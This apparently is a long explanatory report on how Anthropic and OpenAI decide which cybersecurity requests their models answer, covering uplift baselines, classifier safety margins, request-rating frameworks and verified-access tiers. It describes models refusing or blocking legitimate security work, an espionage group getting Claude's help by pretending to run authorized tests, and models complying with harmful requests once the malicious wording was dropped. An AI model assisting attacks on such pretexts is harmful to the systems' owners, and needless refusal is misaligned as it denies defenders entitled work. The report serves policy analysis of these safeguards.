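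Capability gain corresponds roughly to *p*₁ − *p*₀, and discoverability affects how many attackers will benefit. Anthropic also considers the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model reports ten flaws and only one is real, the output is less useful to an attacker who can't tell which one it is. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the time, money or expertise an attack takes, so the score isn't zero just because a human expert could do the same work.

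On this scale, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but the same jailbreak gets level 0 today because the baseline has changed.

### When the baseline keeps moving

An AI model's help with Log4Shell now adds less to an attacker's abilities for two reasons. Defenders patched most systems and learned to recognize attacks, so knowledge of the flaw became less useful. Attackers also gained other ways to get that knowledge, so a model's refusal no longer stops them. A lower score for how much a model adds reflects a safer world when defense has improved. If only the attackers' alternatives have improved, the world may be as dangerous as before or more so, and the lower score means only that one developer's refusal would make little difference.

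In that second case, standards can loosen with each release. At the invented prices, an uplift of up to 5 points is acceptable. If attackers initially succeed 2% of the time, one developer could release a model that raises this to 6%. A second could then release a model that raises it to 10% and correctly say that it adds only 4 points to what is available. After five such releases, attackers would succeed 22% of the time. Every developer would have stayed below the limit, but the total uplift would be 20 points, four times what would have been acceptable in one step.

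Each developer's arithmetic in this example is correct. Once the fourth model is out, withholding the fifth prevents only 4 points' worth of harm. But each developer ignores that its own release becomes part of the baseline the next developer uses. Anthropic includes such a comparison in its own rules. It aims to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so what Fable 5 may do expands as its competitors improve.

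Models' abilities can improve quickly. AISI measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have exceeded that trend. At that rate, the tasks models could complete became almost four times as long in the nine months between August 2025, the date of the newest models in the RAND trial, and the publication of the trial's results.

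A stricter test of what counts as "widely available" would be a better remedy than ignoring competitors. A developer that ignored them and refused everything above the 2021 baseline would turn away defenders who ask about Log4Shell, while attackers would use another model or a scanner. Help should count as widely available only if an ordinary attacker can get it in practice, at a similar price and quality. It should not be enough that a rival's model could provide it with its safeguards off. An outside body such as AISI is better placed to judge this, because developers know much less about their competitors' models than about their own.

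Developers could also report uplift since a fixed date alongside uplift over current rivals. Rodriguez and colleagues' basket of attacks would allow this, much as a price index does. A release that makes the basket 3% cheaper than last month looks minor, but hospitals and software vendors could use a 60% fall in its cost since 2024 to judge how much better their defenses need to be. OpenAI's Critical threshold has some of the same advantage, since a competitor's release doesn't change it.

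## How developers decide which security requests to answer

An estimate of uplift helps a developer decide how careful to be with a model as a whole. The developer also needs rules for individual requests. Its safeguards have to apply these rules within seconds, and the requester's identity is usually unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI have published parts of their rules, and researchers at Irregular have proposed a more systematic way to write them.

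### What the safeguards can see

A provider's safeguards can check the request, any attached code or files, and the model's answer, but not whether the user owns the target server or has permission to attack it.

Irregular suggests considering how harmful a request is likely to be, how much expertise it takes to answer, what the user has asked before, and whether the request concerns something current, such as a newly published flaw. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than a long-standing user with a record of defensive research.

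Irregular gives particular weight to expertise. Few people need expert techniques, and most of them work for known organizations that can confirm their identity. Irregular therefore recommends some form of verification for dual-use requests above a certain level of difficulty. Verification would be hardest on independent researchers, who may work at an expert level without an employer to vouch for them.

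Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, describes a two-stage safeguard. A detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate AI model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Running the separate model only on flagged conversations saves computing power. The separate model can correct the probe's false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful conversations that the probe misses because it doesn't examine them.

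Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, including imitations of the jailbreaks that worry it most and attacks its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they can enable large-scale abuse.

### Anthropic's four categories

After Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what it wanted the model's classifiers to block and allow. The list sorts security work into four categories.

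| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the potential harm is great | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Professionals do this work every day, but it imitates real attacks | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
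| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models can find | The work tends toward defense | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, asking about historical vulnerabilities | There is little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

This scheme doesn't cover scams, game cheating or getting around a website's bot protections. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block some of these activities and doesn't consider others harmful.

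The distinction between prohibited and high-risk work made no difference to ordinary Fable 5 users, because the classifiers were supposed to block both. It mattered for Anthropic's plans, because the company expected to allow high-risk work once it could tell who was doing it and under what authorization.

Anthropic prohibits evading detection and copying data out of a network because these activities can do great harm and often appear in real attacks, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly practice them. A red team may need to do both in a realistic test, since a blue team that trains only against easily noticed intruders learns little about stealthy ones. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, although this requires much of the same knowledge as writing malware.

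Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they couldn't. The company believes that defenders generally gain more than attackers from finding flaws, except for very complex ones that usually only top experts can find. These categories are difficult to apply to a request because nobody can tell in advance what a search of a program will turn up. The classifier has to go by the difficulty of the task or wait until the model has found something.

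### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk category as a safety margin, even though it considers these requests probably harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A harmful request that got past the safeguards could therefore do more damage than with earlier models. Anthropic expected the extra false refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

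A more capable model may justify a wider margin, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose 100,000 security requests arrive, 100 of them from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 90 of the attackers' requests and blocks 1,000 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it stops 99 and blocks 5,000. The wide margin therefore stops nine more of the attackers' requests but blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones, or about 444 for each additional attacker's request stopped.

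If each false refusal costs a legitimate user $50, the wide margin costs about $22,000 for each additional attacker's request it stops. If a successful attack does $1 million of harm, an answer that raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points does $20,000 of expected harm, so the wide margin isn't quite worth its cost. If the answer raises that chance by 10 points, the expected harm is $100,000 and the wide margin is clearly worth it.

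A wide safety margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. A narrow jailbreak may unblock only one kind of answer, and if that answer was inside the margin, the attacker has probably gained something harmless. Anthropic says this was true of the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026, including the one that led to the model's suspension that month. Anthropic responded to that jailbreak with a new classifier, which blocks it more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

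According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often security professionals encountered them.

### How the rules changed in later models

Opus 5 came out later in July with nearly the same rules as Fable 5, except that everyone could now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Anthropic still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. It reasoned that developers have the source code of their own programs and need to check it, while an attacker often has only the binary.

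This boundary is easier to apply than the one for Fable 5, because a classifier can distinguish source code from a binary. But it is only a rough guide to who is asking. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program such as Apache ActiveMQ, and a company that buys commercial software usually gets only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in binaries.

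SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The change also gave ordinary users much more ability to find flaws, though writing exploits remained blocked. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, with safeguards off, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%. It was much weaker at exploiting the flaws it found, producing four complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13.

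The two blocked categories kept their names. Anthropic's July rules for other models, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, described prohibited activities as almost always malicious, with little or no legitimate defensive use. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement about Fable 5 that defenders regularly use some of these activities.

By October 2026 Anthropic described the boundaries differently. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says all users may look for vulnerabilities in their "own source code", though a classifier can't easily check whose code it is. The page also says the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Malware reverse engineering had been on Fable 5's benign list, so either Anthropic has moved it off that list or the safety margin catches much of it.

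The absolute prohibitions may have narrowed too. A later version of the page lists activities that Anthropic forbids even to approved security professionals, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and physical damage. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include writing malware or evading detection, and some approved organizations may develop offensive tools.

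In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new Fable model, again with strong cybersecurity safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new Fable model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. A developer can reduce blocking by moving a boundary, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, by shrinking the safety margin, or by training a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's claim best fits a more accurate classifier, since a smaller margin alone would let more harmful requests through.

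### Topic, intent and content

A developer can base its rules on the topic of a request, the user's intent or the content of the answer. Under a topic rule, an assistant might refuse every request about malware. This is simple and predictable, but it denies help to analysts cleaning up after an attack as well as criminals planning one. Anthropic's categories are narrower because they separate writing malware from studying it.

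An intent rule is based on what the user seems to want. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* argues that such rules are unreliable because malicious users can hide their purpose.

Linder and colleagues at Irregular gave three leading AI models two requests to collect stored passwords and erase the record of having done so. The requests differed only in their opening words, which stated a malicious purpose in one of them. All three models refused that request and complied with the other.

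Refusing the openly malicious request was reasonable, and Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, even from approved users. The mistake was answering the other request. Experts judged that the requested action would carry out core parts of an attack, had limited defensive benefit and was uncommon in legitimate work, yet an attacker only had to leave out the incriminating words to get help. One pair of requests can't show how often this happens, but all three models made the same mistake, which suggests it wasn't a quirk of one developer's training.

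Under a content rule, developers decide whether to answer a request based on what the answer would enable someone to do, whatever reason the user gives. Rewording the request therefore makes less difference, but an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing get the same response. Anthropic says context distinguishes legitimate from harmful high-risk work, and by context it means facts about the user that the content of a request seldom reveals.

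### Irregular's five ratings

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a content-based framework that rates each request on five dimensions to weigh how much an answer would help attackers against how much it would help defenders.

| Dimension | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
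| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
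| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

The rating for offensive risk depends on how much damage an attack could do, how far it could spread, how quickly it would take effect, whether the victim could undo it, and how likely someone would be to notice it.

Technical complexity counts both for and against answering a request. A more expert answer helps an attacker more, but it also lets less experienced defenders do work they couldn't do alone.

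To develop the framework, security experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly malicious and rated them by technical substance, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently. Each such pair meant the framework was missing something, so the experts added a dimension or redrew a boundary. They continued until they found no obvious counterexamples. Linder and colleagues describe the result as organized expert judgment and don't claim that it measures anything objectively.

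In one of their examples, a request to review private code grows in four steps. The table lists their rating of each step beside the category it would probably fall into under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.

| Request | Offensive action contribution | Probable category for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the code for syntax errors and unused parts | None or almost none | Benign |
| Scan it for common vulnerabilities | Minimal | Low-risk dual use, unless other models couldn't find the flaws |
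| Write an exploit for any that turn up | Meaningful | High-risk dual use |
| Find vulnerable targets and attack them | Full or nearly full | High-risk dual use |

Anthropic's categories combine the last two steps, while Irregular's rating separates them. The difference matters because a tester may need an exploit for a client's code, but the owners of systems found through a search are very unlikely to have agreed to an attack. A request to attack systems found that way is therefore some evidence that the user lacks authorization.

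A developer has to choose which combinations of ratings to allow, and Linder and colleagues give three sample policies. The most restrictive allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The other two use all five dimensions. In the next table, the last request would be quite uncommon among legitimate users, and the others would be quite common.

| Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Defensive benefit | Permissive policy | Middle policy | Restrictive policy |
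|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Meaningful | Medium | Expert | Significant | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Meaningful | Medium | Expert | Moderate | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The two middle rows differ only in defensive benefit, and that difference changes the middle policy's decision. A developer who disagrees with a decision can therefore see which rating produced it and argue about that rating.

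The restrictive policy would also refuse to review a company's internet address settings and suggest more secure ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too strict in practice. They don't recommend any of the three policies, since the right choice depends on how much risk an organization will accept.

The results depend on how accurate the ratings are. The experts mostly agreed on how much of an attack a request would accomplish, but they disagreed on whether extracting data from one type of Windows file required the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. They found it hardest to estimate how often legitimate users make a request, because each drew on experience from a different career. Linder and colleagues recommend combining several experts' ratings and using real data to estimate how often legitimate users make each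 request.

Even perfect data on legitimate users would not include how many attackers make the same request. If 1,000 defenders make each of two requests every month, but 10 attackers make the first and 500 make the second, both requests get the same frequency rating, although answering the second is far riskier. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could also estimate how often attackers make a request.

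Experts rated these requests by hand, which is impossible for a service with millions of users. A provider would have to train a classifier on the experts' ratings, and the classifier would make its own mistakes. Rating requests one at a time also misses harm spread across many requests.

### Choices between answering and refusing

Once the safeguards have labeled a request, a provider can do more than answer or refuse. Irregular lists five options:

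- answer
- answer and monitor
- answer after verifying the user
- refuse and monitor
- refuse

It makes sense for a provider to monitor refused requests because the user may try again in different words. When the provider is unsure about a user, it can grant access provisionally and have a person review the user's behavior.

Developers can also pass a request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A legitimate user usually still gets some help, while an attacker gets only what they could already get by asking Opus 4.8 directly. Preventing harm from Opus 4.8's answers still depends on that model's own safeguards.

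Answering with a weaker model instead of refusing also makes a wide safety margin cheaper. In the invented example, each false refusal cost a legitimate user $50. If the older model's answer is worth $40, the loss falls to $10, and stopping one more attacker's request costs about $4,400 instead of $22,000. The wide margin is then worthwhile even at an uplift of 2 percentage points. For work that only the stronger model can do, such as finding a very subtle flaw, the user still loses nearly all of the answer's value.

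OpenAI also uses partial answers, in which the model helps with the safer part of a request. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request to write and document a working exploit for the React2Shell vulnerability. For an ordinary user of GPT-5.5, a filter may block the conversation and suggest rewording the request or applying for verified access. Otherwise, the model declines to write the exploit but offers alternatives, including a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for spotting attacks in server logs, and a document explaining the flaw and how to fix it.

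GPT-5.5 writes an exploit for a verified defender, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live internet address, it declines and offers a safer way to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialized, authorized work, writes a program to attack the address and tests it on a practice server. OpenAI's safeguards for verified defenders still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

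OpenAI introduced partial answers with GPT-5 in 2025 under the name "safe completions". It argued that a model trained only to comply or refuse has to judge the user's intent, which is especially difficult with dual-use requests. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, which shifts the judgment from the user's intent to the safety of the answer. Linder and colleagues also see partial answers as a way to reduce risk while keeping some of the value for legitimate users.

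In the React2Shell example, the alternatives can preserve much of that value. Someone who runs a website mainly wants to know whether it is vulnerable, whether anyone has attacked it and how to fix it, and the alternatives help with all three. An attacker could use the version scanner to look for targets, but would still need an exploit.

However, the alternatives don't fully replace the exploit for defenders. A tester checking whether a hosting company's protections work still needs a real exploit.

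Partial answers can also reveal too much. Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's conversations and found that the model explained its refusals more fully than its predecessor did, which was mostly an improvement. But when it declined to help with a coordinated campaign of fake social media posts, Opus 5 sometimes explained so much that the user could have anticipated how platforms detect such campaigns.

An assistant that gives a partial answer also has to make clear what it left out. If it supplied a weakened exploit without saying so, it could mislead defenders just as the fake proofs of concept for React2Shell could. In OpenAI's example, the model's reply begins with a statement that it can't create the exploit, before any offer of other help.

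## Stated purpose, context and verified identity

Suppose someone asks an assistant to attack a hospital's web server to see whether it has the React2Shell flaw. This is an ordinary penetration test if the hospital hired the person, but running the same commands without the hospital's permission is a crime in most countries. A rule based only on a request's content has to treat both cases alike.

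Permission also has limits. A client might allow attacks on its website but not its payment system, or allow them only at weekends. OpenAI therefore counts dual-use security work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization, or goes beyond what was authorized.

A model can't check any of this from inside a conversation. A user can paste in a letter of permission from the hospital's director, but anyone could have written it, and the model usually has no way to check with the hospital. The espionage group GTG-1002 got Claude's help by pretending to run authorized tests. Honest testers may gain little by explaining themselves, since models have sometimes refused more often when a user claimed authorization. Patient records on a server the model is connected to would show that the system is real, but not that anyone agreed to the test.

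### How hard each kind of evidence is to fake

A provider can look for evidence beyond the user's word. This table runs from the easiest kind to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | What an impostor needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | One sentence | Nearly everything |
| Surrounding task | Code, notes and a test plan that fit the story | Whether the project is a front |
| Account history | Months of ordinary use, or somebody else's account | Whether the user's aims have changed |
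| Proof of control over a system | Administrator access to it | Whether the person in control is the owner |
| Verified identity | A convincing false ID, or a real person willing to lend theirs | What that person has permission to test |
| Contract | A client who will confirm it | Whether the work stays within its terms |

Proof that the user controls the target comes closest to showing permission, because it concerns the target itself. A provider could give the user a random code and ask them to place it on the server, much as companies that issue website certificates do. But an intruder who already controls the server would pass this test, and a hired tester might need the owner's help to pass it.

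Anthropic uses a similar check on customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers run a command to show that they administer the cloud account that will run Claude. The check does not prove that they control the systems Claude will test.

Verified identity works mainly by deterrence, since a user who has shown a passport knows that the provider could name them to the police. A contract belongs at the bottom of the table only if the provider confirms it with the client, because a contract sent as a file is easier to forge than a passport. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

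Evidence is useful if defenders can produce it much more easily than attackers can. In the earlier invented example, one in 1,000 askers is an attacker, and a successful attack does $1 million of harm. Almost everyone can state a good purpose, so requiring one leaves the attackers' share at about 1 in 1,000. If 60% of defenders but only 1% of attackers can pass an identity check, the attackers' share among those who pass falls to about 1 in 60,000. The expected harm of an answer that raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points then drops from $100 to less than $2.

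The check also raises the expected harm of answering people who don't pass it. That group now consists of about 400 defenders and, almost certainly, the attacker. For them, the expected harm from an answer with a 2-point uplift rises from $20 to about $49, nearly as much as the $50 the answer is worth to an honest user. A developer that follows this arithmetic will become stricter with unverified users once it offers verification, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

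### From structured access to verified access

In 2022 Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for a middle course between releasing a model and withholding it. The developer keeps the model's files and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls. This lets the developer limit what people can do with the model and prevent them from altering it to remove those limits. Any hosted assistant with safeguards fits this description. Verified access goes further by setting different limits for different people.

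With Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was ahead of the trend, to about 50 organizations instead of releasing it generally. By June these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organizations. Choosing partners individually gives a developer good evidence of who they are, but it is slow and favors organizations the developer already knows.

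OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, also from April 2026, argued against limiting such models to a very small number of partners. OpenAI expected criminals to use whatever tools they could get, so it wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. It proposed several levels of access, with stricter vetting, monitoring and security duties for more powerful or permissive models.

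Both companies then built such levels. OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and its *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version in June. OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers in August. At the time, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

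Before October 6, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free program for professionals using Opus and Sonnet, so it didn't include Mythos. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product and said it would expand the program (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On October 6, it introduced three new tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

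OpenAI has returned to restricting access to its strongest security model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber would initially go to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse. OpenAI still offers weaker models to many more defenders, but GPT-6 Cyber is an important exception to the broad access the company argued for in April.

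### Anthropic's three tiers

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most security work, but defenders can apply for the tier of access that suits their jobs.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
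| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

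Individuals who want Defense Access show a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team must document its employer's security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also needs testers with professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one outside credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a listed vulnerability.

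In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement deals most directly with permission, and it depends on the applicant's promise. Anthropic has much better evidence of who its Red Team users are than of whether a particular target's owner has agreed to an attack.

Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. For the models available in October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier without a new review.

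Approval doesn't lift every restriction. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, election interference and requests with a stated malicious intent. Users may still get false refusals for permitted work. The program also leaves Anthropic's safeguards on biology in place.

Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can avoid retention for internal work. Members may use their access only on their own organization's systems and for independent bug bounty research, unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Red Team members also need background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant sign-in.

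In October, the program excluded products that customers operate themselves. By early December, Anthropic was accepting some defensive products, provided that customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. It had also replaced its general target of seven business days for decisions with separate targets for Defense Access and Red Team Access, though high demand was delaying Red Team reviews.

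From December 15, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in too. It will stop accepting API keys, which are passwords that let a program use the model. Until then, keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

The Daybreak Blue tier is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and gives approved organizations access to models trained for security work. The effect of each tier varies by model, as OpenAI explained at the end of November.

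| Model | Ordinary user | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
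| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organizations. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although some had Red access as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The researcher's verification becomes less useful each time OpenAI limits reduced safeguards on a new model to Red.

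Individuals need a paid plan, proof of identity and at least one physical security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in. OpenAI required existing users to meet these rules by October 1. They must also turn on a setting that, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, disables passwords. The setting makes an account harder to steal, but a user who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in.

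Daybreak is off until an approved user or administrator turns it on. Users may not resell their access, build it into a product for customers or test systems without explicit permission. OpenAI's usage policies and some safeguards still apply in both tiers.

Organizations need approval for GPT-6 Cyber in addition to Red, and OpenAI accepts API requests to the model only from internet addresses on an approved list. A stolen API key would therefore work only from one of those addresses.

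### What the completion rates measure

In August, OpenAI published four results from testing how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining administrator rights.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
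| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its training unchanged. Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's training was enough to stop almost all of these requests.

The filters may still matter when a jailbreak defeats the model's training. They may also block milder requests that the model would otherwise answer. The test covered only advanced work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps someone analyze malware or respond to an incident.

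OpenAI can switch off a filter for one approved customer, but a trained refusal is part of the model that every customer uses. To serve advanced testers, the company therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and then had to decide who could use it. That decision matters more than it does with Sol, because GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses so little.

A 95% completion rate measures how often the model complies. It doesn't show that the model is safe to let people use, since a model that helped every criminal would score 100%. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's protection for stored passwords and reads the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use such cookies to get into someone's accounts, and nothing in the request indicates whose Mac it is.

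A model that is willing to answer more requests can also be less skilled. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench under the benchmark's standard step limit. A defender whose requests Sol already answers may have little reason to seek Red access.

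### Who gets left out

Identity checks favor people with an established employer and the right documents. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts restricted access as a practical way to gain time. But O'Shei argues that it protects companies that can afford to meet the requirements, while leaving the independent maintainers whose software they depend on to face automated flaw-finding.

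The developers' main reply is to bring the benefits to people who can't run the strongest models themselves. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers. Security companies can also use OpenAI's models to protect their customers, under the arrangement described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

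Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with the security firm Trail of Bits, reviews open-source code. OpenAI reports that the project had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. A tested patch is much more useful to an overworked maintainer than another report, so the patches are a good answer to part of O'Shei's objection.

Verified-access programs put skilled people who work alone at a disadvantage. A self-employed tester can get Defense Access or Blue, but neither covers the full range of a penetration tester's work. A small firm can apply for Red Team Access without an outside credential, but Anthropic then requires a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A new one-person firm can't meet those conditions. Developers do have some reason to trust organizations with more,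 because organizations leave more records than individuals and are easier to hold responsible.

Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert a capability to other uses and whether a government could force an organization to provide access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

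Neither company gives access only to Americans. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview. A hospital in an excluded country also benefits when someone elsewhere fixes software it uses, but it still gets no help with flaws in its own network.

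### Privacy

Security professionals give up some privacy for fewer refusals. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. An applicant may have to submit a passport and a photo of their face. A tester's conversations can also expose a client's unpatched vulnerabilities to the provider's reviewers and to anyone who breaks into the provider's systems.

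A provider that keeps no records is unlikely to notice an approved user attacking strangers through a series of small requests. Later review matters more when there are fewer filters. One possible compromise is for customers to store the records themselves, an option Anthropic plans to offer eligible organizations under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This would reduce how much sensitive material Anthropic holds, but individual researchers are unlikely to have the infrastructure for it.

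### Companies as gatekeepers

The programs give Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over who can do advanced security work with their models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI warns that even a contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

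These decisions can be wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and asked affected users to reapply under the current rules, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

Someone has to decide who can use a model that writes working exploits, unless it is available to everyone or no one. Governments could decide, but they can obstruct defenders by accident, as they did with the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. Anthropic reduces its discretion somewhat by relying on certifications and registries run by other bodies. It also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but an appeal to someone outside the company would be a better remedy for a researcher who has already supplied all the evidence they have.

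### Stolen accounts and the model's own conduct

A Red account is an attractive target because its models refuse so little. Physical keys and phishing-resistant sign-in protect against someone who tricks a user into revealing a password. They do less against an intruder who takes over the user's computer after sign-in, which is one reason to require company-controlled devices. Limiting the number of users leaves fewer accounts to steal.

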